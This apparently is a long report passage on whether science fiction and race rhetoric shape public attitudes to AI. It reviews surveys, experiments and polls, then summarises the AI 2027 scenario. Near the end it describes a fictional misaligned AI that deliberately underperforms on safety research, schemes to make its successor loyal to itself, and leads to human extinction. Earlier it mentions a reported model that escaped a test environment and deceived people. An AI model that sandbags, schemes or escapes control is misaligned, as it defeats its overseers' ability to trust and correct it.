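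The delay is also small. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime. A company could accept such a delay even in a prisoner's dilemma, especially if it gained a reputation for caution. Both companies are also American, so their restraint is evidence about the race between companies but very weak evidence about China.

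If the first game is the right one, the announcements might still make each company more confident that the others will be careful, but only if the companies can check on each other. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but warned that the measure is easy to manipulate. If a company can appear to be going slowly while going fast, its rivals have little reason to raise their estimate above two-thirds.

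## Whether watching and reading change attitudes to AI

Some people think fiction misleads the public about AI, others think it warns the public, and others fear that stories about AI races encourage real ones. All of them assume that stories change minds. Sceptics think audiences are less easily influenced. They argue that people know a film is invented and mostly use it for jokes and comparisons. In their view, people who fear a technology usually have other reasons, and a scientist or official who blames the film can avoid addressing those reasons.

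Kitzinger (2010), in *Questioning the sci-fi alibi*, used interviews, official documents and media reports to examine how scientists and policy-makers do this. Hughes and Kitzinger (2008), in *Science fiction fears?*, had complained that scholars who wrote about fiction's influence rarely spoke to its audience. None of the ten articles in one journal's special issue on science in novels and films was about what readers or viewers thought. Another article claimed that science fiction had changed public attitudes to cloning, but it was not based on any study of the public.

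### How audiences use films

Hughes and Kitzinger ran 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales. Half the groups began with genetically modified (GM) crops and half with stem cell research, and most then discussed the other topic and nanotechnology. Together, the participants named more than 40 books and films that they thought relevant. The number of references alone does not show that fiction dominated their thinking.

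The way people used the references is less alarming. *Frankenstein* came up in about half the groups. One person found cloning frightening and imagined scientists making a new person, as Frankenstein did. Another said the word "Frankenfoods" always made her laugh because it made her think of monster carrots chasing people down the street. For her, the comparison made the fear of GM crops look silly. People who had heard in the news that a technology could help patients sometimes tried to set the frightening images aside. Hughes and Kitzinger concluded that the fictional image of a technology mattered less than news reports about who was developing it and why.

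Nanotechnology fits the sceptical view less well. In the focus groups, fiction was often the first source people could recall, and sometimes the only one. They mentioned the nanobots in *Red Dwarf* and the tiny robots that heal an android in *Star Trek*. Fiction seems to matter most when people have few other sources of information. If so, it should now have little influence on what people think of chatbots, which they can try for themselves, and more on what they think of a race to superintelligence, which nobody has lived through. But the focus groups didn't discuss AI or AI races.

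Focus groups are also better at showing how people use a story in an argument than whether the story changed their attitudes. The word "Frankenfoods" may have made the woman who laughed about the carrots slightly warier of GM food, but neither she nor the researchers could know.

### The "killer robots" experiment

The clearest opposing view comes from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wonders whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if science fiction had not "primed us with visions of killer robots" (quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS, 2018).

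Young and Carpenter tested part of this idea and describe the results in Good Authority, a political science publication. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which of a list of popular films and television shows, several featuring killer robots, they had seen. To test whether thinking about the Terminator turns people against armed robots, they asked half the sample the film questions first and the other half the weapons questions first. The two groups did not differ significantly in their hostility to the weapons.

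The name of the weapons made no difference either. Carpenter had already tested this in a YouGov survey, which she reported in Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog. She asked 500 Americans about "autonomous weapons" and another 500 about "killer robots", and the difference between their answers was within the margin of error. Nearly 40% of the whole sample strongly opposed the weapons. Carpenter had thought the "killer robots" label might frighten people or might make the subject sound too silly to worry about. It could have done both, to different people, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average.

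Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their views in their own words. Few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons, and Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans fear the weapons themselves. This is what Kitzinger would expect. Their answers are weaker evidence about where the fear came from because, as the Budapest interviews suggested, people don't always know.

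Reminding respondents of *The Terminator* didn't change their answers, but other research suggests that their opinions weren't too firm to change. In Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that Americans support autonomous weapons more when a survey presents them as more necessary. He and Carpenter agree on this, though they disagree about some questions of method.

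Young and Carpenter found an exception only among the people who had seen the most science fiction. These viewers opposed autonomous weapons more than others did, and their opposition was even stronger if they had answered the film questions first.

### What the experiment could have missed

The order of the questions changes only what people have in mind when they answer. If *The Terminator* had permanently turned a tenth of Americans against armed robots in the 1980s, random assignment would put about the same number of these people in each half of the sample. The two halves would give the same answers, and the experiment would find no effect even though the film had changed millions of minds. For the same reason, the experiment can't settle Scharre's question about a world without the film.

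The sample was also too small to detect a modest effect. Suppose opinion splits about evenly. Even if the order of the questions has no influence, two random groups of 500 will differ a little by luck. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this difference, is

√(0.5 × 0.5/500 + 0.5 × 0.5/500) = √0.001 ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which here is 6.2 points. But if the true effect were exactly 6.2 points, the measured difference would fall below that threshold half the time by chance. To have the usual 80% chance of finding an effect, researchers need the true effect to be 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.8 standard errors, or about 9 points.

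A true effect of 5 percentage points, enough to turn a 48% minority into a 53% majority, would have had only about a 35% chance of reaching statistical significance. Detecting a 3-point effect reliably would take about 4,400 people in each group. Using a finer scale than yes or no and adjusting for traits such as age would each improve these odds somewhat, but the lack of a significant effect here still means only that there is probably no large effect.

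Small numbers also make the result for heavy viewers less certain. If these fans were a fifth of the sample, each half would have had only 100 of them, and the same calculation gives a threshold of about 20 points. A significant result in such a small group means that the fans reacted very strongly or that chance exaggerated a weaker reaction. It would be worth repeating the experiment with a few thousand fans before relying on this result.

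Young and Carpenter's results are therefore good evidence that campaigners can't frighten the public just by mentioning killer robots, but poor evidence about the effect of watching films over a lifetime.

### Do science-fiction viewers think differently?

In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023) asked 121 people how much science fiction had influenced their view of AI. Of these, 113 said it had done so at least slightly, including 16 who said it had done so extremely. But the researchers had looked for respondents on internet forums about science fiction and AI, and then among their own contacts, and 41 of the 121 had doctorates. The answers also show only how much people believe fiction influenced them.

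Comparing viewers of science fiction with non-viewers avoids relying on people's own theories about what influenced them. In March 2020, a team led by Paul Brewer surveyed a representative sample of Americans. According to the University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020), 67% of people who often watched science fiction thought the country should do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch it. Brewer found this fascinating because the films so often make AI look bad.

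This does not necessarily contradict Young and Carpenter, who found that heavy viewers were more hostile than other people. They asked about weapons, while Brewer's team asked about AI in general, and a *Star Trek* fan can want better AI but oppose letting it choose whom to shoot.

People who already like AI may choose to watch more science fiction (self-selection), so the 12-point gap doesn't show that films make people like AI.

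Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, looked at the same survey more closely. It covered 1,936 people in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. The researchers measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4. When they adjusted for age, sex, education, income, politics, religion, trust in scientists and reliance on technology, among other things, most of the gap disappeared. They estimated that people who watched science fiction nearly every day scored only about 0.12 points higher than otherwise similar people who rarely watched it, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

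The second round of questions allowed a better test. If films make people like AI, frequent viewers should have warmed to AI more than other people over the six months. The estimated difference in how much attitudes changed between near-daily viewers and people who rarely watched was 0.06 points, again indistinguishable from zero. With a margin of error from about −0.12 to +0.24, a large average effect over those months is unlikely. Attitudes to AI improved about 0.3 points more among people who followed technology news nearly every day than among those who rarely followed it.

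These results are the best survey evidence for the sceptics, but they may understate fiction's influence. If a girl comes to love technology by watching *Star Trek* and grows up to support AI as a result, adjusting for her reliance on technology and interest in technology news removes part of the effect researchers are looking for. Measuring change over six months may also miss the effect on someone who has watched science fiction for thirty years, since any effect probably occurred before the first interview.

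The average may also hide opposite effects. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science-fiction fans scored 2.89 and non-viewers 2.30. But among the fans, those who often talked about technology scored 1.77 and those who never did scored 2.65. Brewer and colleagues suggest that cheerful news coverage makes the friendly machines in films more believable, while people tend to dwell on the frightening ones in conversation. This is plausible, but adding these combinations and one between news and conversation to the model raised the share of variation in attitudes it explained only from 48.5% to 49.3%. Brewer and colleagues warn against overstating these combined effects.

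The survey's respondents also gave the first thing that came to mind about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, and only 35 of the 1,936 mentioned the *Terminator* films or Skynet. Those who mentioned fiction were neither more nor less supportive of AI than the rest. As with the focus groups, people may readily think of a film without basing their opinion on it.

### Finding films realistic

For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020. Almost as many respondents said they got information about AI from entertainment (560) as from the news (572). People who named entertainment were more likely than others to think that AI could replace jobs or run surveillance, but so were people who named the news. People who named entertainment were no more likely than others to think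 that AI could take over the world, although one would most expect them to pick up that belief from films. Only 228 respondents thought AI could take over the world, while 624 thought it could replace human jobs.

The researchers found larger differences between people who thought entertainment media depict AI realistically and people who thought the depictions unrealistic. Of those who thought them realistic, 42% said they could have an affectionate relationship with an AI, compared with 15% of the others. They were also more likely to be optimistic about the future of AI (83% compared with 64%). These percentages leave out people who gave neutral answers.

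*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* also reports that people who found the depictions realistic were more likely to believe AI could take over the world. But the difference in its published counts is only 24% against 19%, and in groups of this size a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. This result is too weak to use as evidence that realistic films spread fear of an AI takeover.

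Even the stronger links could arise because people's beliefs about AI affect how they judge a film, rather than because the film changes their beliefs. In *Her*, a man falls in love with his computer's operating system. Someone who already thinks that people could love an AI will find the film more realistic than someone who finds the idea absurd. Of the people who rated each title, 54% called *Her* realistic and 35% said the same of the *Terminator* series, but these ratings may reflect what people believed about AI before watching.

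None of these surveys measured whether people watched stories about AI races or expected such a race. They also mostly measured overall support or optimism, which could miss a real change. *Fictional scenarios, real concerns*, by Eichmeier, Bao and colleagues, linked attention to science fiction to both the risks and the benefits that Americans saw in editing human genes. If fiction makes a technology seem both more dangerous and more useful, the two effects could cancel out in a survey that measures only support.

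People who watch more science fiction can also be more supportive of a technology without being more likely to expect it. In February 2024, 1,015 Americans answered questions about uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. After adjustments for age, income and other traits, those who watched more science fiction were more supportive of both ideas. They were also more likely to expect planets to be made habitable, but no more likely to expect mind uploading.

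### Showing people a robot film

Randomly assigning people to films avoids self-selection. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, showed each of 56 students one of two full-length films. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his care robot. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has no robots, journalists interview the inventor of a time machine. The students found the two films equally absorbing. They answered questions immediately afterwards and again about two weeks later.

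Students who had watched *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of what robots might do for old people. They scored one point higher than the other students on a five-point scale, and nearly all of the difference remained after two weeks. This is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the questions was whether they could name several chores that a robot could do for an elderly person, and they had just watched a robot do them.

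The film had no detectable overall effect on the students' willingness to use such a robot themselves or for a relative. The difference was 0.16 points immediately afterwards and 0.12 two weeks later. With so few students, the researchers had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the film raised willingness by about 0.7 points or more, so the experiment can't rule out a smaller but still sizeable effect.

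Appel and colleagues put more emphasis on an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of robots felt that robots fitted better with their principles, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. But the researchers randomly assigned only the film, so the students who felt that robots matched their principles may have liked robots all along. Appel and colleagues also suggest that a clearer idea of a robot could put some people off, which would explain why the overall effect was so small.

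The film gave students a lasting picture of a care robot without clearly making them want one, which fits the distinction between imagining and favouring. A race story might work in the same way, though a gentle comedy about a robot is very different from *Colossus*.

Viewers may also discount stories that are obviously far from real life. Appel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people answering questions about the real world used information from a fantastical story, but relied on it less than on information from a story with an ordinary setting. This suggests that *Artificial*, which takes place mostly in offices, would influence beliefs more than *Tron: Ares*, in which soldiers step out of a computer.

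Another experiment did concern AI, but used pictures instead of a film. As Brewer and colleagues describe it, James Bingaman and three co-workers showed people either menacing images, such as Skynet and the robot villain Ultron, or harmless helper robots. They paired the images with a message presenting AI as either social progress or a danger people might be unable to contain. Support for AI was highest among people who saw friendly robots with the hopeful message and lowest among those who saw the villains with the frightening one. This suggests that a film affects attitudes more when the news carries the same message, which would help explain why a list of film titles had so little effect in Young and Carpenter's survey.

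### Dystopian fiction and rebellion

The strongest experimental evidence that fiction changes political attitudes does not involve AI or robots. *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, by the political scientists Calvert Jones and Celia Paris, reports three experiments with 272 adults and more than 700 college-age people. Some participants read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which young people rebel against a cruel government, and watched scenes from the film. In the first experiment, another group read a passage and watched scenes from *Divergent*, a similar series. Control groups read and watched nothing.

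Participants then used a slider to rate how justified various actions were against an unjust government, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Across the three experiments, *The Hunger Games* raised the average for armed rebellion from 20 to 27 and for violent protest from 21 to 27. Both averages moved only a short way along the slider and stayed much closer to "never" than to "always". Jones and Paris describe such changes as percentage points in Good Authority, which could give the false impression that 7% of people changed sides.

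In the second experiment, violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have no evil government, had no significant effect, so violence alone probably did not explain the earlier result. In the third, some participants read and watched real news about protests in Thailand, including tear gas, water cannon and bloody injuries. The news had little effect on their views, while people who had seen *The Hunger Games* were more willing to justify violent protest. The fiction had more effect than the real news, which is evidence against the view that audiences simply set fiction aside.

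But the third experiment's result is less clear than that comparison suggests. According to the appendix to *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, *The Hunger Games* raised support for violent protest and armed rebellion by only about 5 points over the group that saw nothing, which was not statistically significant. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction and so make it easier to call a result significant. The combined result for armed rebellion would still be significant under a stricter test. But the participants answered in the same session, so we don't know whether the effect would last two weeks.

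Other attitudes barely differed between the groups. Support for peaceful civil disobedience was 74 among people who had seen nothing and 73 among those who had seen *The Hunger Games*, and trust in politicians was 37 and 39 on a similar scale. Viewers became more willing to justify what the heroes do, but no more cynical about politics in general. This fits what Green and Appel reported in their review about claims that drive a plot.

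### Comparing the effects

The experiments and surveys used different scales, so the table gives the main results as a percentage of each scale's full length. Moving from one end of a scale to the other would be 100%. These percentages are a rough guide, since the same percentage may represent a bigger change on one scale than on another.

| Research | Subject | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
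| Appel and colleagues | Robots | Clear idea of care robots, after a robot film or another film | 25% |
| Appel and colleagues | Robots | Willingness to use them, after the same films | 4%, could be zero |
| Brewer and colleagues | AI | Change in support over six months, near-daily science-fiction viewers or people who rarely watch | 1.5%, could be zero |
| Young and Carpenter | Autonomous weapons | Opposition, with film questions first or last | None found, but effects below about 9 points were easy to miss |
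| Jones and Paris | Neither AI nor robots | Support for armed rebellion, after *The Hunger Games* or nothing | 7% |
| Jones and Paris | Neither AI nor robots | Trust in politicians, after the same | 2%, could be zero |

The largest difference by far was in what people could picture. The only clear change in attitude was about a third as large, and it was on the specific question the story was about. General attitudes, such as support for AI or trust in politicians, hardly changed. Following technology news almost daily was associated with greater support for AI, by 7.5% of the scale, and *The Hunger Games* increased support for armed rebellion by about as much. However, the news result is only a correlation, and the difference built up over months.

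*The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of English-language research published up to 2025, describes fiction's influence as complex and strongly dependent on context. That is a fair description of these results, but it would also fit a set of small studies that disagree partly by chance. Only the surveys by Brewer's team and by Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample directly about policy, and neither showed participants a film.

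The sceptics are probably right that one more robot film will not turn the public for or against AI. The claim that stories change nothing would be harder to defend, because the *Hunger Games* experiments found a change in the view that the plot promoted most strongly. If the same is true of race stories, which none of these researchers used, *Artificial* would have little effect on whether viewers like AI, but more on whether they think a company that is afraid of losing will skip its safety tests. A survey about general support for AI would not measure that second effect.

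A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to watch *Colossus*, *The Terminator* or a film without computers. Participants would then rate, on a 100-point slider, how likely machines are to rebel and how likely rival governments are to give up control of their machines out of fear of each other. *Colossus* should raise the second rating more than *The Terminator* does. If ratings typically vary by about 25 points from person to person, 200 people in each group would be enough to detect a 7-point change like the one Jones and Paris found. Written scenarios such as *AI 2027* would be easier to test than films, because the researcher could remove the rival from the text and leave the rest unchanged.

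## Whether talk of a race changes what the public wants

A speech about beating China to advanced AI makes much the same claim as a race story, without the characters or the plot. Researchers have tested short messages of this kind on the public. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), a survey of American attitudes, included an experiment on how people respond to arguments about an arms race with China.

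All participants first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning and both countries were spending billions on surveillance, autonomous weapons and propaganda. One group read nothing more, while each of the others also read a short news article. One article quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

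Participants then said how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that America should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Center for the Governance of AI's chapter on the experiment, reports that people on average weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so people's views on military spending barely predicted their views on cooperation. The official's call to stay ahead had little effect on either answer. The Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, while the Hawking article, which described the same danger, made no clear difference.

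This odd pattern may be partly luck. Three articles and two statements give six comparisons. If no article had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or just over a quarter.

The opening text is a bigger problem for testing whether race talk matters, because it told everyone, including the people who read no article, that a race was beginning. The experiment could therefore compare different ways of talking about a race, but couldn't measure the effect of mentioning one. If the opening text had already alarmed people, the official could do little to increase their alarm.

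### Speed and rivalry in current polls

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. In the poll, 64% said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly".

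Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that in February 63% had said "too quickly" and only 2% "too slowly". The two polls don't establish that opinion hardly moved in between, because Pew recorded 16% as "not sure", while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds. Some of AP-NORC's "about right" answers may have come from people who would have told Pew that they didn't know.

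Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey that asked 3,488 adults how important it was "for the U.S. to be the world's leader" in developing AI. 43% said it was extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. Among adults under 30, 26% chose one of the top two answers, compared with 56% of those 65 and over.

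Pew also asked which country was more advanced, and 36% of people named China, 12% named the United States, and a third weren't sure. The belief that China is ahead could feed a self-fulfilling race, but it isn't new. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 52% of those who rated China's AI research called it above average or the best in the world, and 46% of those who rated America's said the same.

Many Americans care about winning the AI race, but more care about keeping AI under human control. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

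Republicans care more about leading than Democrats do (54% compared with 34% in the Pew survey), and Donald Trump often says that America is in a race for global dominance. Republicans may have learned from Trump to care about leading, or people who care a lot about national strength may be more likely to be Republicans. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

People can also expect conflict over AI without wanting to hurry its development. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technology and national security, nearly nine in ten Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years (Semafor, *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds*, 2025). Yet when the same partners asked about safety rules, 80% wanted the government to keep them even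 if AI developed more slowly, and only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

### What changes when a question mentions China

That Gallup question set safety against speed without naming a rival, but other pollsters have named one. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll in which voters chose between careful development, to manage risks, and rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. In September 2026, Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's description of the issue as whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the Public First poll's figures.

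| Poll | Cautious answer | Faster answer | Rival in the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly: 80% | Develop as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules: 9% | No |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop carefully: about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% | Yes |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause to reduce the risks: 48% | Continue: 31% | Yes, by Politico's description |

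Mentioning China did not obviously make people less cautious, since the Fox News poll found as much caution as Gallup's. Caution had much less support in the Politico poll, where the cautious answer was a pause. People may object more to stopping than to losing a lead. But the polls used different samples at different times, and "careful" is easy to agree with, since a voter could choose it while assuming that America would stay ahead anyway.

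A better test would put both questions to the same people. America's New Majority Project did roughly this in an older poll. After people considered the threat of China leading in AI, support for the fastest development rose by 14 points to 33%. This is the clearest sign in these polls that talk of a rival can shift opinion, though most people still didn't want maximum speed. The poll probably exaggerates the effect. The project was looking for arguments against restrictions, and people who are asked the same question again after hearing about a threat can guess which answer the pollster wants. The poll also had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China.

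Voters want both AI safety and a lead over China, but most seem to choose safety when pollsters ask them to pick one. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules in April 2026 even if America might lose its lead. In an earlier survey by the same firm, Change Research, a majority also wanted to keep that lead and slow China's progress. The preference for safety may hold only in surveys, where giving up the lead has no consequences for respondents.

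Polls by organisations with a stake in the answer can give a different impression by leaving out the trade-off. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), from a technology industry group, found that 69% of voters would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the race, but it didn't ask them to give anything up in return. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll paid for by a coalition of artists' organisations that wants limits on AI. In that poll, safeguards were more popular than leading China in technology, which is consistent with TechNet's result.

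When the Rainey Center tested arguments for building data centres, the warning that China would otherwise win the "AI arms race" scored 30%, while messages about water and power, property taxes and blue-collar jobs scored 35% to 37%. The gap is small, but it doesn't suggest that mentioning China is especially persuasive to the public, whatever its effect in Washington.

In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, most respondents wanted AI to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Both can happen only if China slows down too or the United States is far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead, and few Americans told Pew that their country was ahead.

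An international agreement would be one way out of a race, but support for one depends on the question. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that 55% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June 2026 supported coordinating with allies on standards, while 26% opposed it. A month earlier, Fox News (2026) found voters split 51% to 49% on whether America should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently. Neither question named China as a partner, but an agreement without China would do little for the people in the CBS survey.

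### Newer tests of messages

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly varied the mention of rivalry with China, a shared danger or cooperation and then measured support for developing AI quickly, regulating it or pausing. The nearest American research is less rigorous. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups held in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women used dials to rate messages about AI risk as they listened.

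In the first round, the script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. This worked much better, and many participants were horrified. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script and didn't randomly assign people to the two versions, so the new story may not fully explain the improvement.

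Some conservative men in a focus group worried that if America regulated itself, nothing would restrain China. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. For them, the fear of losing a race was a reason to extend the rules to China rather than abandon them. A focus group can't reliably show how common this view is.

In the second round, participants also brought up films, including *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Mission: Impossible*. *Mission: Impossible* has a race in it, but Engagious doesn't say whether anyone mentioned that. The script had described the risks as sounding like science fiction and Hollywood, so we can infer little from these films about what people would have thought of unprompted.

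### Opinion outside the United States

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in seven countries. Respondents answered the question "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" on a seven-point scale. Support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States, somewhat lower in Germany and Brazil, and lowest in South Africa and India, though still substantial there. People who saw AI as very risky were more supportive, while political ideology made no clear difference.

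The study also included a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between invented policies with randomly varied features, and their choices were used to infer which features they preferred. Across the seven countries, people preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, and international rules to national ones. The experiment doesn't appear to have varied rivalry, so it can't show whether reminding people of a rival's progress would have changed those preferences.

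The Chinese result still matters for the argument that America must race because China will not hold back, since it suggests that the Chinese public isn't demanding unregulated AI. People can also support rules without being pessimistic about AI. In an older survey of students in China, published by the Jamestown Foundation, 80% thought AI would do more good than harm. However, respondents in China may hesitate to reject regulation by their own government, and Beijing can set its AI policy without winning an election.

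People in other countries have also heard that there is a race. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026) reports on a Public First poll in which many people in countries allied with the United States saw China as the leader. Someone in Britain who thinks this could want to catch up, buy Chinese technology or stay out of the contest.

### How far the results apply to race stories

No known study has compared the effects of a race plot with those of another AI plot. The message experiments are a poor substitute because a paragraph quoting an official isn't very absorbing, and most Americans have already heard that China is a competitor. *Colossus* could show them something less familiar, such as why rival governments might give up the ability to turn off their AI systems. Its effect could be larger than that of a message, or smaller because people know the story is invented.

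The messages also differ from one another in what they recommend, as do the stories. The official in one of Zhang and Dafoe's messages wanted America to win, which is roughly the moral of *Tron: Ares*, except that the film's race is between companies. Their Musk article, which warned of war, was closer to *Colossus*. If the 2019 result is real and applies to fiction, both of which are large assumptions, stories in which the race itself is the disaster would reduce support for racing more than stories with a worthy winner would raise it.

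A poll on how fast AI should be developed couldn't reliably detect whether a film about an AI race changed what people want, because a film that convinced viewers a race was coming might make some want to slow down and others want to hurry. Researchers would have to ask separately whether people think rivals will cut corners and what they want their own government to do about it.

Two interviews for the Associated Press's report on the AP-NORC poll show that the film and the race can be separate in people's minds. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator*, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, didn't mention a film but rejected the argument about China, which she summed up as "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

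## AI 2027 and other written scenarios

The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario follows an American company and a Chinese one as they race to build superintelligence, and it has two endings, "race" and "slowdown". In the "race" ending, American officials accept the argument about China that Stewart, the teacher in Utah, rejected, and almost everyone on Earth dies. The "slowdown" ending is happier.

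Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI, where he wrote internal reports on how a race to AGI might unfold. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an excellent record, and two younger researchers, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it to make it more entertaining.

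### How Kokotajlo's team wrote it

The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. When they got to the strangest parts of 2027, they ran war games to get ideas. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes the usual game, in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours acting out a crisis. Players have included congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most games end with superintelligence. Every game has had cyberattacks, and a few have ended in a world war.

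The game begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen it. Because the players start in the middle of a race, their choices may reveal something about how people behave in one, but they can't show that a race is likely.

The main page of AI 2027 mentions about 25 war games and comments from more than 100 people, who did not necessarily agree with the result. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, recommended the scenario, while Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, attacked it.

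AI 2027 is accompanied by separate research on computing power and how fast AI might improve, but its political predictions are based on much less evidence. In Jasmine Sun's *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, a 2025 interview, Kokotajlo says that he and his coauthors asked congressional staff and people at Washington think tanks what they expected, then went with the best guess. An early draft wrongly predicted that California's safety bill, SB 1047, would become law. Because what governments do in an AI race is mostly politics, the race is among the least certain parts of the scenario.

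### The race and its two endings

In AI 2027, an American company called OpenBrain uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. In mid-2026 China's leader, who has always distrusted software companies, gives in to officials who warn that he is losing the race. He brings the country's AI research together around one company, DeepCent, and starts a giant data centre beside a nuclear power station. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's latest system, Agent-2. America retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage.

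By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals are not the ones its makers intended, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The company's safety team notices that some copies get better at safety research when random noise is added to them, which suggests that Agent-4 has been deliberately doing the work badly. The evidence is not conclusive, and DeepCent is only two months behind. After a whistleblower tells the *New York Times*, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

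In the race ending, which the AI Futures Project wrote first, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. China is falling further behind, and its leader has begun to fear that AI will escape human control, so he offers huge concessions in return for a pause. "Why stop when we are winning?" OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, and he refuses the offer. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their systems with a single AI meant to serve them both, but the American and Chinese systems have designed it to serve their own interests. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

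In the slowdown ending, the committee decides to investigate. According to the summary in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned, shuts it down and then builds systems that its researchers can understand. America slows down without waiting for a treaty, but it keeps its lead because the government takes computing power from other American companies and gives it to OpenBrain. The result is a future that is wonderful in most respects.

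*AI 2027* recommends neither ending as a plan. The group behind it wrote the race ending because it seemed the most plausible, then looked for a way to reach a good outcome from the same starting point and found that harder. In July 2026 the group published its own recommendations. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), it wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI companies more open and spread power among more companies and countries.

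### How the dates have held up

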